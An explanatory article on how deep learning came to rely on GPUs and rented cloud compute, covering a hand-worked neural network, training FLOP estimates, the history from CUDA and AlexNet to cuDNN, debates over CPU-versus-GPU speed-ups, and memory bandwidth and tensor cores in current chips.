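# How deep learning has depended on GPUs and on the cloud platforms that rent them to businesses

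## What are GPUs, deep learning and cloud AI platforms?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Programmers set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers. Chatbots, image generators, speech recognition and machine translation all now depend on it. The method takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw video-game images, or on newer chips built for the same arithmetic. Researchers had developed much of the method by the 1980s, but it became the leading approach to AI only after 2012, when a network trained on two GPUs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.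 Most organisations that use deep learning today own few or none of these chips, and rent them, or finished models that run on them, from cloud companies.

### A neural network small enough to work by hand

The adjustable functions in deep learning are neural networks, which consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. The weights are the adjustable numbers, and training changes only them. The unit then applies one more small step before passing the total on. In a common version, it replaces a negative total with zero. Without some nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. "Deep" just means that the network has many layers, and large modern networks have dozens.

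A small network could predict a flat's monthly rent from two inputs, the floor area in tens of square metres and the number of rooms. Between the inputs and the output is one layer of two units, A and B, so the network has six weights, four leading into A and B and two leading out. (Real networks also add an adjustable constant to each total, but this one leaves it out.) The first example is a flat of 50 square metres with two rooms that rents for $1,000, so the inputs are 5 and 2 and the right answer, in hundreds of dollars, is 10.

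Training begins with a forward pass, which runs the inputs through the network. With the starting weights in the table below, A's total is 1 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 7 and B's is 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4. The output is 1 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, a guess of $900. The error is 9 − 10 = −1.

The backward pass then works out a slope for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly. (Strictly, the slopes are for half the square of the error, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) For the two weights next to the output, the slope is the error times the number that the weight multiplied: −1 × 7 = −7 for A and −1 × 4 = −4 for B. For the earlier weights, the procedure first carries the error back by multiplying it by the later weights. A's share is −1 × 1 = −1 and B's is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and multiplying each share by the two inputs gives the remaining four slopes. A negative slope means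 that raising the weight would bring the guess closer.

The last step is the update, which moves each weight a little way against its slope, here by one hundredth of it.

| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area to A | 1 | −5 | 1.05 |
| Rooms to A | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| Area to B | 2 | −2.5 | 2.025 |
| Rooms to B | −3 | −1 | −2.99 |
| A to output | 1 | −7 | 1.07 |
| B to output | 0.5 | −4 | 0.54 |

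On a second pass, the guess for the same flat is 10.04, or about $1,004. Getting one flat right is of little use, so training repeats the loop over many flats, in small steps, until one set of weights does fairly well on all of them and, with luck, on flats it was not trained on.

The forward pass took six multiplications, one per weight. The backward pass took eight and the update six more, so a single example took twenty multiplications and a handful of additions. Engineers measure this work in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. A large network needs nearly as many additions as multiplications, and one update serves a whole batch of examples, so the update adds very little work per example. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training takes about six FLOPs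 per weight per example, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For a language model, every word fragment in the training text counts as an example. A network with a billion weights, small by current standards, trained on a trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At a trillion operations a second, which a good desktop computer's main processor can reach, that would take around 190 years.

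The method is practical because so much of the work can happen at the same time. A's total does not depend on B's, so two pieces of hardware could compute them side by side. The same is true of thousands of units in a wide layer and many examples in a batch. Only the layers must be computed one after another. Mathematicians write the sums for a whole layer and a whole batch as the multiplication of two grids of numbers, called matrices.

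Training repeats the full loop over all the examples, while inference runs only the forward pass, on new data and with the weights fixed. A letting agent who puts a new flat through the finished rent network is doing inference, and so is a chatbot each time it replies. One reply takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the total across all replies is large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and development. The group had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and a smaller part to the final training runs of its models.

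### CPUs, GPUs and other AI accelerators

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary programs. It has a small number of fast, flexible cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simple ones. Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, compares the two by how they run threads, which are sequences of operations that run one step after another. According to its *Introduction* for programmers, a CPU executes a few tens of threads at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU executes thousands, each more slowly, and gets through far more work in total. A GPU devotes a larger share of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does, and a smaller share to keeping data close at hand and controlling which instruction comes next.

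Nvidia has a commercial interest in this comparison, but a graphics handout from Oregon State University (2025) describes much the same trade-off. According to the handout, CPUs suit programs with irregular data and irregular flow, where each step depends on what has just happened, and GPUs suit programs that do the same thing to large, regular blocks of data. Software that works through a tax return, with its many exceptions, therefore belongs on a CPU, while a layer of a neural network belongs on a GPU. The core counts are not directly comparable, because a GPU "core" is a much simpler circuit than a CPU core. The handout also gives the name that programmers use for it outside Nvidia's own system, "processing element".

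Early GPUs could only do graphics. Their circuits carried out fixed steps in drawing a three-dimensional scene, and by 2003 programmers could write their own code for some of those steps. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, its proprietary software for programming GPUs for work other than graphics, which let scientists use the chips without having to express their problems in terms of graphics.

GPUs now have rivals for neural-network work. Chips used mainly for neural-network arithmetic, including GPUs, are usually called AI accelerators. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a paper for competition regulators, sorts them into GPUs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and chips custom-built for one kind of job. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known custom design, and Amazon has its own, called Trainium. The OECD concedes that the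 line between GPUs and custom chips is blurry, since GPUs began as custom chips for graphics. All accelerators are fast at matrix multiplication. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, write in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that accelerators are several orders of magnitude faster at it than CPUs. They offer this as a general remark without a measurement, and the real ratio depends a good deal on the chips and the program.

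AI chips vary in speed, so a simple count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed on low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this arithmetic, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real jobs don't run at peak speed, but it lets chips from different makers be added together. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power (often just "compute") at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

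### Renting computing power

Accelerators are expensive and not much use on their own. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, AI work needs large clusters of them, with a denser power supply, better cooling and faster networks than ordinary data centres have. This makes renting them through the cloud appealing. Under Mell and Grance's 2011 definition, which the OECD uses, cloud computing gives customers "on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources". A company owns a data centre full of machines, and customers use some of them over the internet for as long as they need. AI work is usually billed by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, so a firm that runs eight GPUs for ten hours pays for 80 GPU-hours, plus storage and network traffic. Larger customers often negotiate contracts instead, committing to a minimum yearly spend in return for dedicated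 capacity.

The biggest data-centre operators are called hyperscalers, though writers disagree about which companies qualify. The OECD reserves the word for the three largest cloud sellers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI adds Oracle and Meta, and estimates that the five together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The wider list is more useful here because it reflects who owns the hardware. Unlike the other four, Meta has built its data centres mainly to run its own services, though on the same scale, which is why Carpinelli and colleagues call it a "quasi-hyperscaler". That may change, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in July 2026 that the company was exploring the sale of computing power, as Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg*.

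Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. CoreWeave is the most prominent, and others include Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Some newer entrants began by running data centres for cryptocurrency. *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, puts neoclouds' combined revenue for 2025 at more than $25 billion. Their fourth-quarter revenue was up 223% on the year before, though from a small base. Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) puts the whole cloud infrastructure market at $500 billion for the twelve months to June 2026.

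A cloud AI platform rents chips, tools for building models, or ready-made models to businesses over the internet. A drug company might rent GPUs to train a network on its own laboratory data. An insurer might send claim letters to a ready-made model and pay per word fragment, and it may never learn which chip ran the model. Some companies are both customers and sellers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing power from cloud companies and sells access to the models it runs there. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the world's ten largest cloud infrastructure providers. SpaceX, the rocket company, also develops AI models and, according to Epoch AI, rents out computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

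### Dependence on compute, on GPUs and on a few providers

The common remark that deep learning "depends on GPUs in the cloud" conflates three claims: that deep learning depends on large amounts of compute, whatever chip supplies it; that it depends on GPUs in particular; and that it depends on a few large providers. Any of these could be true while the others were false, or true for some users of deep learning and not for others.

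Deep learning developers can depend on a cloud provider without depending on GPUs, or on GPUs without a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. A developer who trains on TPUs needs as much arithmetic as anyone else but no GPUs. That developer may be tied more closely to one provider, since the OECD observes that the big technology companies have typically offered their custom chips only through their own clouds (it also notes reports that Google was looking to place TPUs with other cloud companies). A researcher who owns a single GPU depends on Nvidia's hardware but not on a cloud company.

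Epoch AI loosely uses "AI accelerators" and "GPUs" as other names for AI chips in general. This is harmless when counting total computing power. But if every AI chip is a GPU, saying that deep learning needs GPUs means little more than that it needs AI chips, and Google's TPUs can no longer be a counterexample.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about compute can be tested by comparing models trained with different amounts of calculation and estimating how far better methods have reduced the amount required. The claim about GPUs depends on whether other chips can do the same work, at what price, and how much software someone would have to rewrite. The claim about providers depends on who owns the hardware, what the contracts commit customers to, and what it costs to leave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of the most capable models do not own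 the chips they use, but this does not show how hard it would be for them to leave a provider, because a developer with five providers to choose from is much freer than a developer with one. Evidence about training is also easier to check than evidence about ownership. Researchers can repeat a training experiment, but developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and outsiders have to infer the number from electricity use, spending and press reports.

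## Why did deep learning take off on GPUs?

Deep learning moved onto GPUs between about 2007 and 2014, mostly through small university groups using cards made for video games. They reported speed-ups of 10 to 70 times over ordinary processors, and used the speed to train networks that broke records in image recognition. The largest of those figures aren't reliable comparisons of one chip with another, but GPUs did have a smaller advantage that was enough to change who could do this research.

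### Programming a GPU before and after CUDA

A few people ran neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed, but they had to express the arithmetic as a drawing task. They usually stored a grid of numbers as an image, with the numbers in place of colours, and wrote a small program of the kind that games use to shade a surface. They then told the card to draw a rectangle. The card ran the program once for every pixel, and the resulting image held the answers.

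In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained and ran a two-layer network on a GPU more than three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Part of the appeal was that every PC now had a GPU. They wrote that dedicated machine-learning hardware "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". Ian Buck later led the development of CUDA at Nvidia.

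NVIDIA (2006) unveiled CUDA in November 2006, along with what it called the first C compiler for a GPU, and promised speeds up to 100 times those of "traditional approaches". Because C is widely used, many scientists could now program the card in a language they already knew. By February 2007 they could download a test version for Windows or Linux and run it on a GeForce 8800, a gaming card (Computer Graphics World, 2007). The finished version followed later that year. Programmers marked which functions and data belonged on the GPU, and could call ready-made mathematical routines. According to NVIDIA (2007), the same program would adapt to GPUs with more or fewer processors, and would also run on a CPU for debugging. The company's examples of fields that might use CUDA included medical imaging, molecular biology, oil exploration and finance, but did not include neural networks.

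CUDA let programmers use a GPU without expressing their calculations as graphics operations, but writing fast code was still difficult. To get full speed from a card of that period, a programmer had to divide the work into blocks of threads, fit the numbers that each block shared into 16 kilobytes of fast memory, and arrange for neighbouring threads to read neighbouring addresses. For the next few years, anyone who wanted to train a large network on a GPU had to learn how to do this or have a colleague who could.

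### The first large networks on gaming cards

Raina, Madhavan and Ng, at Stanford, wanted to train deep belief networks with 100 million weights (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). These networks learn patterns in unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, partly, they said, because a larger network could take weeks to train on a CPU. Spreading the training over several computers was difficult because each update to the weights depends on the one before.

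The researchers' main problem on the GPU was moving data. A GPU has its own memory, and when they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, copying the grids in and out took most of the time. They therefore kept all the weights on the GPU for the whole run and loaded training examples in large chunks, so it could make one update after another without waiting for the computer's main memory.

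They timed an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, against a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. The CPU ran the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries, so it was a reasonable baseline. The table shows how long each took to process a million examples, for single layers of four sizes.

| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
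| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The 70-fold speedup reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different kind of network than the example beside it, a four-layer network of about 100 million weights whose training time fell from several weeks to around a day. Each unit in the four-layer network was connected only to a small patch of the image, which split the work into many small matrices. When Raina and colleagues timed two networks of that design, the GPU was about 10 times as fast as the CPU.

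A year later, a Swiss group used the same model of card for a much simpler method. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks by backpropagation, the ordinary procedure of forward pass, backward pass and update. Many researchers at the time thought this worked badly in networks with many layers, so they trained the layers one by one first or used more specialised designs. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that deep networks might just need more training time. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Before each pass through the training images, they slightly stretched, rotated and warped every image, so they almost never trained the network on the same image twice.

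Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% and 0.40% for the best previously published results, which came from more complicated methods. A difference of four or five digits could be due to chance, so the record means little. It matters more that a decades-old method, given enough computing power, could match the complicated ones. The run took 114 hours on a GPU, which carried out the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the group's CPU. At the CPU's speed, it would have taken about half a year. The group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but one benchmark of small grey images of ten digits was weak evidence for such a broad claim.

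### AlexNet

In 2012, a result in a much harder contest, the yearly ImageNet competition, persuaded the rest of the field. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and the competition used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories that include many breeds of dog. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The network that won in 2012 is now called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, then a student at the University of Toronto.

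Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a convolutional network with 60 million weights in eight layers. A convolutional network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, so it can respond to an edge or a patch of fur wherever one appears. They trained the network on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. It was too big for one card, so they put half the units on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Ninety passes through the training images took five to six days.

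Their winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network of the kind that took six days to train on the two cards had an error of 18.2%, though retellings often credit it with the 15.3%. It would still have won by eight points, a far larger margin than the one on handwritten digits.

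The network's success depended on more than GPUs. The labelled photographs had not existed a few years earlier. The team also used units that replace negative totals with zero, and in a small test a network with these units reached a given training error in a sixth of the passes that an older type needed. To stop the network from memorising its examples, they used dropout, which randomly switched off half of the units in two layers during training. Without dropout, or without the shifted and mirrored copies of the images they added, the network overfitted badly. But these methods were useful only to someone who could train a large network, and dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the memory on current GPUs and the training time they were willing to tolerate. They expected better results just from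 waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

They did not train the same network on CPUs, so their paper contains no measurement of what the GPUs contributed.

### A thousand machines or three

Two experiments on unlabelled video stills, one run on CPUs and the other on GPUs, come closest to such a measurement. Andrew Ng, a co-author of the 2009 Stanford paper, worked on both.

In the first experiment, described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), Google researchers trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to compress and reconstruct one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The images were unlabeled. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Each copy of the network was split across 169 machines, and five copies worked on different portions of the data, sending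 their updates to central servers that held the current weights. Afterwards the team looked for individual units that responded to particular objects. The best "face" unit could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, where always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. When the team removed images with faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Another unit responded to cats, which made the experiment famous.

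Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, set out to do the same with commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware. Each of their servers held four GTX 680 gaming cards, and three servers could train a billion-weight network in a couple of days. They collected their own 10 million YouTube images and trained a network of very similar design with 1.8 billion weights. The unit that best detected faces scored 88.2% on a test that they weighted to match Google's.

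| | Google, CPUs | Stanford, GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | "a couple of days" |
| Size of network | 1 billion weights | 1 billion weights or more |
| Method | All layers together | One layer at a time |

The chips cannot account for why one GPU appeared to do the work of more than a thousand CPU cores. A core in a good desktop processor of 2009 could do about 25 billion operations a second at its peak. If Google's cores were similar, the whole cluster could in principle do some 400 trillion, while the 12 GPUs together managed roughly 12 trillion with well-written code. On paper, Google had about thirty times as much computing capacity. Much of it probably went unused while machines waited for data from one another. Some of the difference must also come from the training methods, since Google's team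 adjusted all the layers at once while the Stanford team trained them one by one. Neither group set a target accuracy and timed how long each system took to reach it.

The comparison is mostly about coordination, because a few fast processors close together are much easier to keep busy than thousands of slow ones spread around a data centre. Coates and colleagues still had trouble keeping their GPUs busy. By their estimate, sending a copy of 250 million weights over an ordinary office network would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds per image to work out how to change them. They therefore bought InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network used in supercomputing. Their first GPU program also ran at less than a third of the card's peak speed. They fixed this partly by redesigning the neural network to suit the GPU, an early example of researchers doing so. They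 grouped units so that every unit in a block received the same inputs, which let the card process the block as one ordinary matrix multiplication.

The Stanford group cared most about access. They thought the resources behind Google's experiment were likely out of reach for most deep learning researchers, whereas a university department could buy three servers. AlexNet had needed only two gaming cards. In these years GPUs spread large-scale work beyond the companies that owned data centres. Larger networks did not always perform better, though. Coates and colleagues used all 16 of their servers to train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, but its best unit for detecting faces scored 86.5%, slightly below the smaller network's best.

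### Was the CPU code just badly written?

Some chip designers thought that speed-ups of this kind came mainly from comparing GPUs with poorly tuned CPU programs. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) took 14 common calculations that split easily into parallel parts, tuned the code for both kinds of chip, and ran it on a GTX 280 GPU and Intel's four-core Core i7-960. The GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average, and it was slower on two of the calculations. In one case, they reduced a published speed-up from 114 times to 5 times by using all the CPU's cores, its vector instructions (which perform several operations at once) and a better layout of data in memory.

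All of these researchers worked for Intel, which sold CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel* quoted a reply from Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, that the real myth was that any developer could easily get better performance out of multi-core CPUs. Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley replied more carefully in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*. They pointed out that Intel had compared a GPU from June 2008 with a CPU from October 2009, a gap of 16 months, which is nearly a full generation in that industry. They also complained that the Intel paper did not describe its test data well enough for anyone to repeat the work. But they agreed with its main point. They argued that a speed-up of 100 times measures what a programmer gained by replacing an old program with a new one, which is useful to people who were running the old program, but that nobody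 should present it as a comparison of chips.

Two of Intel's 14 calculations, matrix multiplication and convolution, make up most of the work in a neural network, though none of the 14 was itself a neural network. Lee and colleagues measured the GPU at 364 billion operations a second on matrix multiplication and the CPU at 94 billion, which made the GPU 3.9 times as fast. On convolution it was 2.8 times as fast. They left out the time spent copying data to the card. This omission generally favours the GPU, but it matters less for training because the weights can stay on the card throughout.

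These ratios are hard to reconcile with a figure of 70 for the same model of card. Part of the gap is due to the CPUs, since Raina and colleagues' had two cores and Intel's had four. The rest shows up in Raina and colleagues' timings. Between the second and last rows of the first table above, the number of weights rises about 11-fold, the GPU's time 9-fold and the CPU's time 42-fold. Most of the jump from 16 to 73 therefore comes from the CPU slowing down on large matrices, perhaps because they no longer fitted in its fast memory. A better program might have avoided some of that slowdown. The 16-fold figure is more believable, and against four cores it would be about 8. Cireşan and colleagues' factor of 40 needs a similar reduction. They conceded that vector instructions could in theory make a CPU up to four times as fast, but dismissed this as "not enough". If their CPU program did not use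 these instructions, as the remark suggests, a better one might have cut the factor to 10, even before it used the processor's other cores.

In 2011, *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, by Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao at Google, reported how long a speech-recognition network took to process one second of speech. A simple CPU program took 3.89 seconds, too slow for live use. Vector instructions cut this to 1.36 seconds. Switching to 8-bit whole numbers and processing several slices of sound at a time cut it to 0.36 seconds, more than ten times as fast as the original program, with no loss of accuracy in the full speech recogniser. A GPU on the same machine took 0.49 seconds processing the slices one at a time and 0.02 seconds processing 128 together.

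The GPU was about 195, 68 or 18 times as fast, depending on the CPU program used for comparison. Even the figure of 18 probably overstates the gap between whole chips, since Vanhoucke and colleagues seem to have used only one of the CPU's four cores. But their GPU program used a general-purpose matrix library and none of the 8-bit tricks. They also timed a finished network rather than the training of one. Training suits GPUs better than recognizing live speech does, because all the examples are available from the start and the card can always work on large batches.

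The tests suggest that around 2010 a gaming GPU did neural-network arithmetic roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as a good CPU when skilled programmers had tuned both. Even Intel's engineers found the GPU ahead on the operations neural networks rely on. A difference that large matters to a researcher deciding what to try next. At a quarter of the speed, AlexNet's six days of training would have become more than three weeks, and the team trained many versions. The larger published speedups were also real in Anderson and colleagues' sense, because most researchers did not have a CPU program as good as Intel's and were not going to write one.

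GPUs were not strictly necessary for deep learning. Google's experiment is good evidence that a rich enough organisation could train a very large network on CPUs. Without GPUs, the field would probably still have advanced, but more slowly and in fewer places.

### Libraries that hid the GPU

A GPU's speed was of little use to researchers who could not program it, but programming one gradually became easier. In 2009 Volodymyr Mnih at Toronto wrote CUDAMat, which let people do matrix arithmetic on a GPU from Python, a much easier language than C. Google's engineers used it for the GPU side of their speech test. Krizhevsky and colleagues published the GPU code behind AlexNet, so other groups could train convolutional networks without writing their own GPU code. Coates and colleagues, including Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, suggested that someone might package routines like theirs into an optimised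 library.

The frameworks Theano (from the University of Montreal), Torch, and Caffe (from Berkeley) let a user describe a network as a list of layers or a set of formulas. The framework supplied the backward pass and sent the arithmetic to the GPU. In Caffe, moving a training run from CPU to GPU meant changing one setting. But each framework's developers still had to write and tune their own GPU routines, and redo much of that work when Nvidia released a new chip design.

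Nvidia took over that job in September 2014 with cuDNN, a free but proprietary library of the operations that neural networks use most, especially convolution. Its engineers tuned each routine for Nvidia's chips, and the main frameworks soon called cuDNN in place of their own code. A student could now train a convolutional network on a gaming card without knowing how to program a GPU, and could make the same program run faster by installing a new card or a new version of the library. The library ran only on Nvidia's GPUs, which later became one reason customers found it hard to leave Nvidia.

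## Why do GPUs suit this work, and how do thousands of them train one model?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network, including the work that cuDNN took over, comes down to multiplying matrices. GPUs are fast at this because they can compute the numbers in the result independently, many at a time, and use each number they fetch from memory in many calculations. A large model needs so much of this arithmetic that a single GPU would take centuries to train it. Developers therefore split the training across thousands of GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging results and waiting for one another.

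### A layer as a matrix multiplication

The first layer of the rent network has two units, A and B. A adds the area and the number of rooms, and B takes twice the area minus three times the number of rooms. The table gives their totals for three flats, starting with the one from the earlier example.

| Area | Rooms | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
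| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Multiplying a three-by-two grid, or matrix, of inputs by a two-by-two matrix of weights gives a three-by-two matrix of totals. Each total depends only on one row of inputs and one column of weights, so six processors could compute all six at once. A layer in a large language model might have 8,000 units and process 4,000 word fragments, or tokens, at a time. That makes 32 million independent totals, more than enough to occupy every core on a GPU.

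### How much arithmetic a training run takes

The rule of thumb of six FLOPs per weight per token comes from counting matrix multiplications. The forward pass needs one for each layer, at 2 FLOPs per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass needs two more of the same size. One combines the layer's errors with its inputs to get the slopes for the weights, which engineers call gradients. The other combines the errors with the weights to carry them back to the previous layer. Each costs another 2 FLOPs per weight, so the total is 6:

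training FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The rent network's backward pass took eight multiplications instead of the twelve this rule predicts, because its first layer has no earlier layer to carry errors back to. In a network with dozens of layers, the saving is negligible. According to EleutherAI, an open research group, papers from OpenAI and DeepMind proposed the rule and confirmed it by experiment.

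Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A single H100 running constantly at its full 16-bit speed would need about 200 years to do this.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), covers two exceptions to the rule. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which include a step called attention that compares each token with the others in the text. The rule leaves out the arithmetic this step adds, which is small for short texts. In a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. The other exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks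 of weights, so the rule should count only the weights that a token uses.

### Arithmetic and data movement

A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and the fetching often takes longer. Which one sets the pace depends on the calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it moves. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a guide to GPU programming, gives the limit that follows from this, which engineers call the roofline:

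attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the memory can deliver each second. In *All About Rooflines*, Austin and colleagues put the H100's peak at about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs a second and its bandwidth at 3.35 trillion bytes a second, a ratio of about 295 FLOPs per byte. A calculation that does fewer FLOPs per byte than this leaves some of the H100's arithmetic circuits idle, however well written the program is.

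Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOPs. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the chip moves 6n² bytes to read the two matrices and write the result. The intensity is therefore n/3 FLOPs per byte, so it grows with the size of the matrices. The table compares matrix multiplications of two sizes with multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is a single column of numbers.

| Calculation on an H100 | FLOPs | Bytes moved | FLOPs per byte | Highest attainable share of peak speed |
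| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two matrices, n = 4,096 | 137 billion | 101 million | 1,365 | 100% |
| Two matrices, n = 256 | 34 million | 0.4 million | 85 | 29% |
| Matrix and vector, n = 4,096 | 34 million | 34 million | 1 | 0.3% |

The last two calculations involve the same amount of arithmetic, but the vector one moves 85 times as many bytes because it uses each weight only once before fetching the next.

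A network that processes one example at a time does this kind of matrix-and-vector work. With a batch of examples, the chip can use each weight many times per fetch, and the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. An H100 therefore needs batches of about 300 tokens to stay busy. Training easily reaches that size, since a batch can hold millions of tokens. But a chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, so serving a single user leaves most of the GPU's computing capacity idle. Companies avoid this by processing many users' replies together. Batching doesn't help much with the attention step, because each conversation has its own stored data that the chip must fetch.

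The n/3 formula assumes that the chip reads each matrix from main memory only once. Large matrices don't fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits, so programmers cut them into tiles and reuse each tile as much as possible before replacing it. In MLC's example, 16-by-16 tiles allow 8 FLOPs per byte and 64-by-64 tiles allow 32. Much of the hand-tuning in libraries like cuDNN goes into choosing tiles and loading the next one while the chip works on the current one.

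Few calculations besides matrix multiplication need proportionally less data as they grow. Austin and colleagues think this largely explains why researchers use networks made mostly of matrix multiplications. They add in the introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* that promising network designs often fail because they run inefficiently on large numbers of chips, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. So GPUs suit deep learning partly because researchers have dropped the designs that run poorly on them. Other chips built for matrix multiplication benefit from the same selection. Google's TPU v5e, for example, needs about 240 FLOPs per byte, close to the H100's figure.

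### Tensor cores and fast memory

An H100 contains 132 units called streaming multiprocessors. Austin and colleagues' chapter *How to Think About GPUs* describes them as cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. Each unit has two kinds of arithmetic circuit, ordinary CUDA cores and tensor cores. The CUDA cores do jobs such as replacing negative totals with zero, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on the chapter. The tensor cores do the matrix multiplication, taking in small blocks of two matrices, multiplying them and adding up the products. The gaming cards described in the previous section had no tensor cores.

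Much of the speed of Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation of data-centre GPU, comes from these circuits. According to NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 0.13 petaFLOP/s, where a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second. Its peak for 16-bit matrix multiplication is 4 petaFLOP/s, 31 times as much, and halving the size of the numbers would account for only a small part of that difference.

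Faster arithmetic is of little use without faster memory. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has eight stacks that hold 288 gigabytes in total. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia gave the bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second at the launch in January 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expected the first shipments to reach closer to 20, because memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's target. Nvidia's specifications now list 19.2.

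| Rubin GPU, type of arithmetic | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) |
| --- | --- |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 0.13 |
| 16-bit | 4 |
| 8-bit, training | 17.5 |
| 4-bit, training | 35 |
| 4-bit, inference | 50 |

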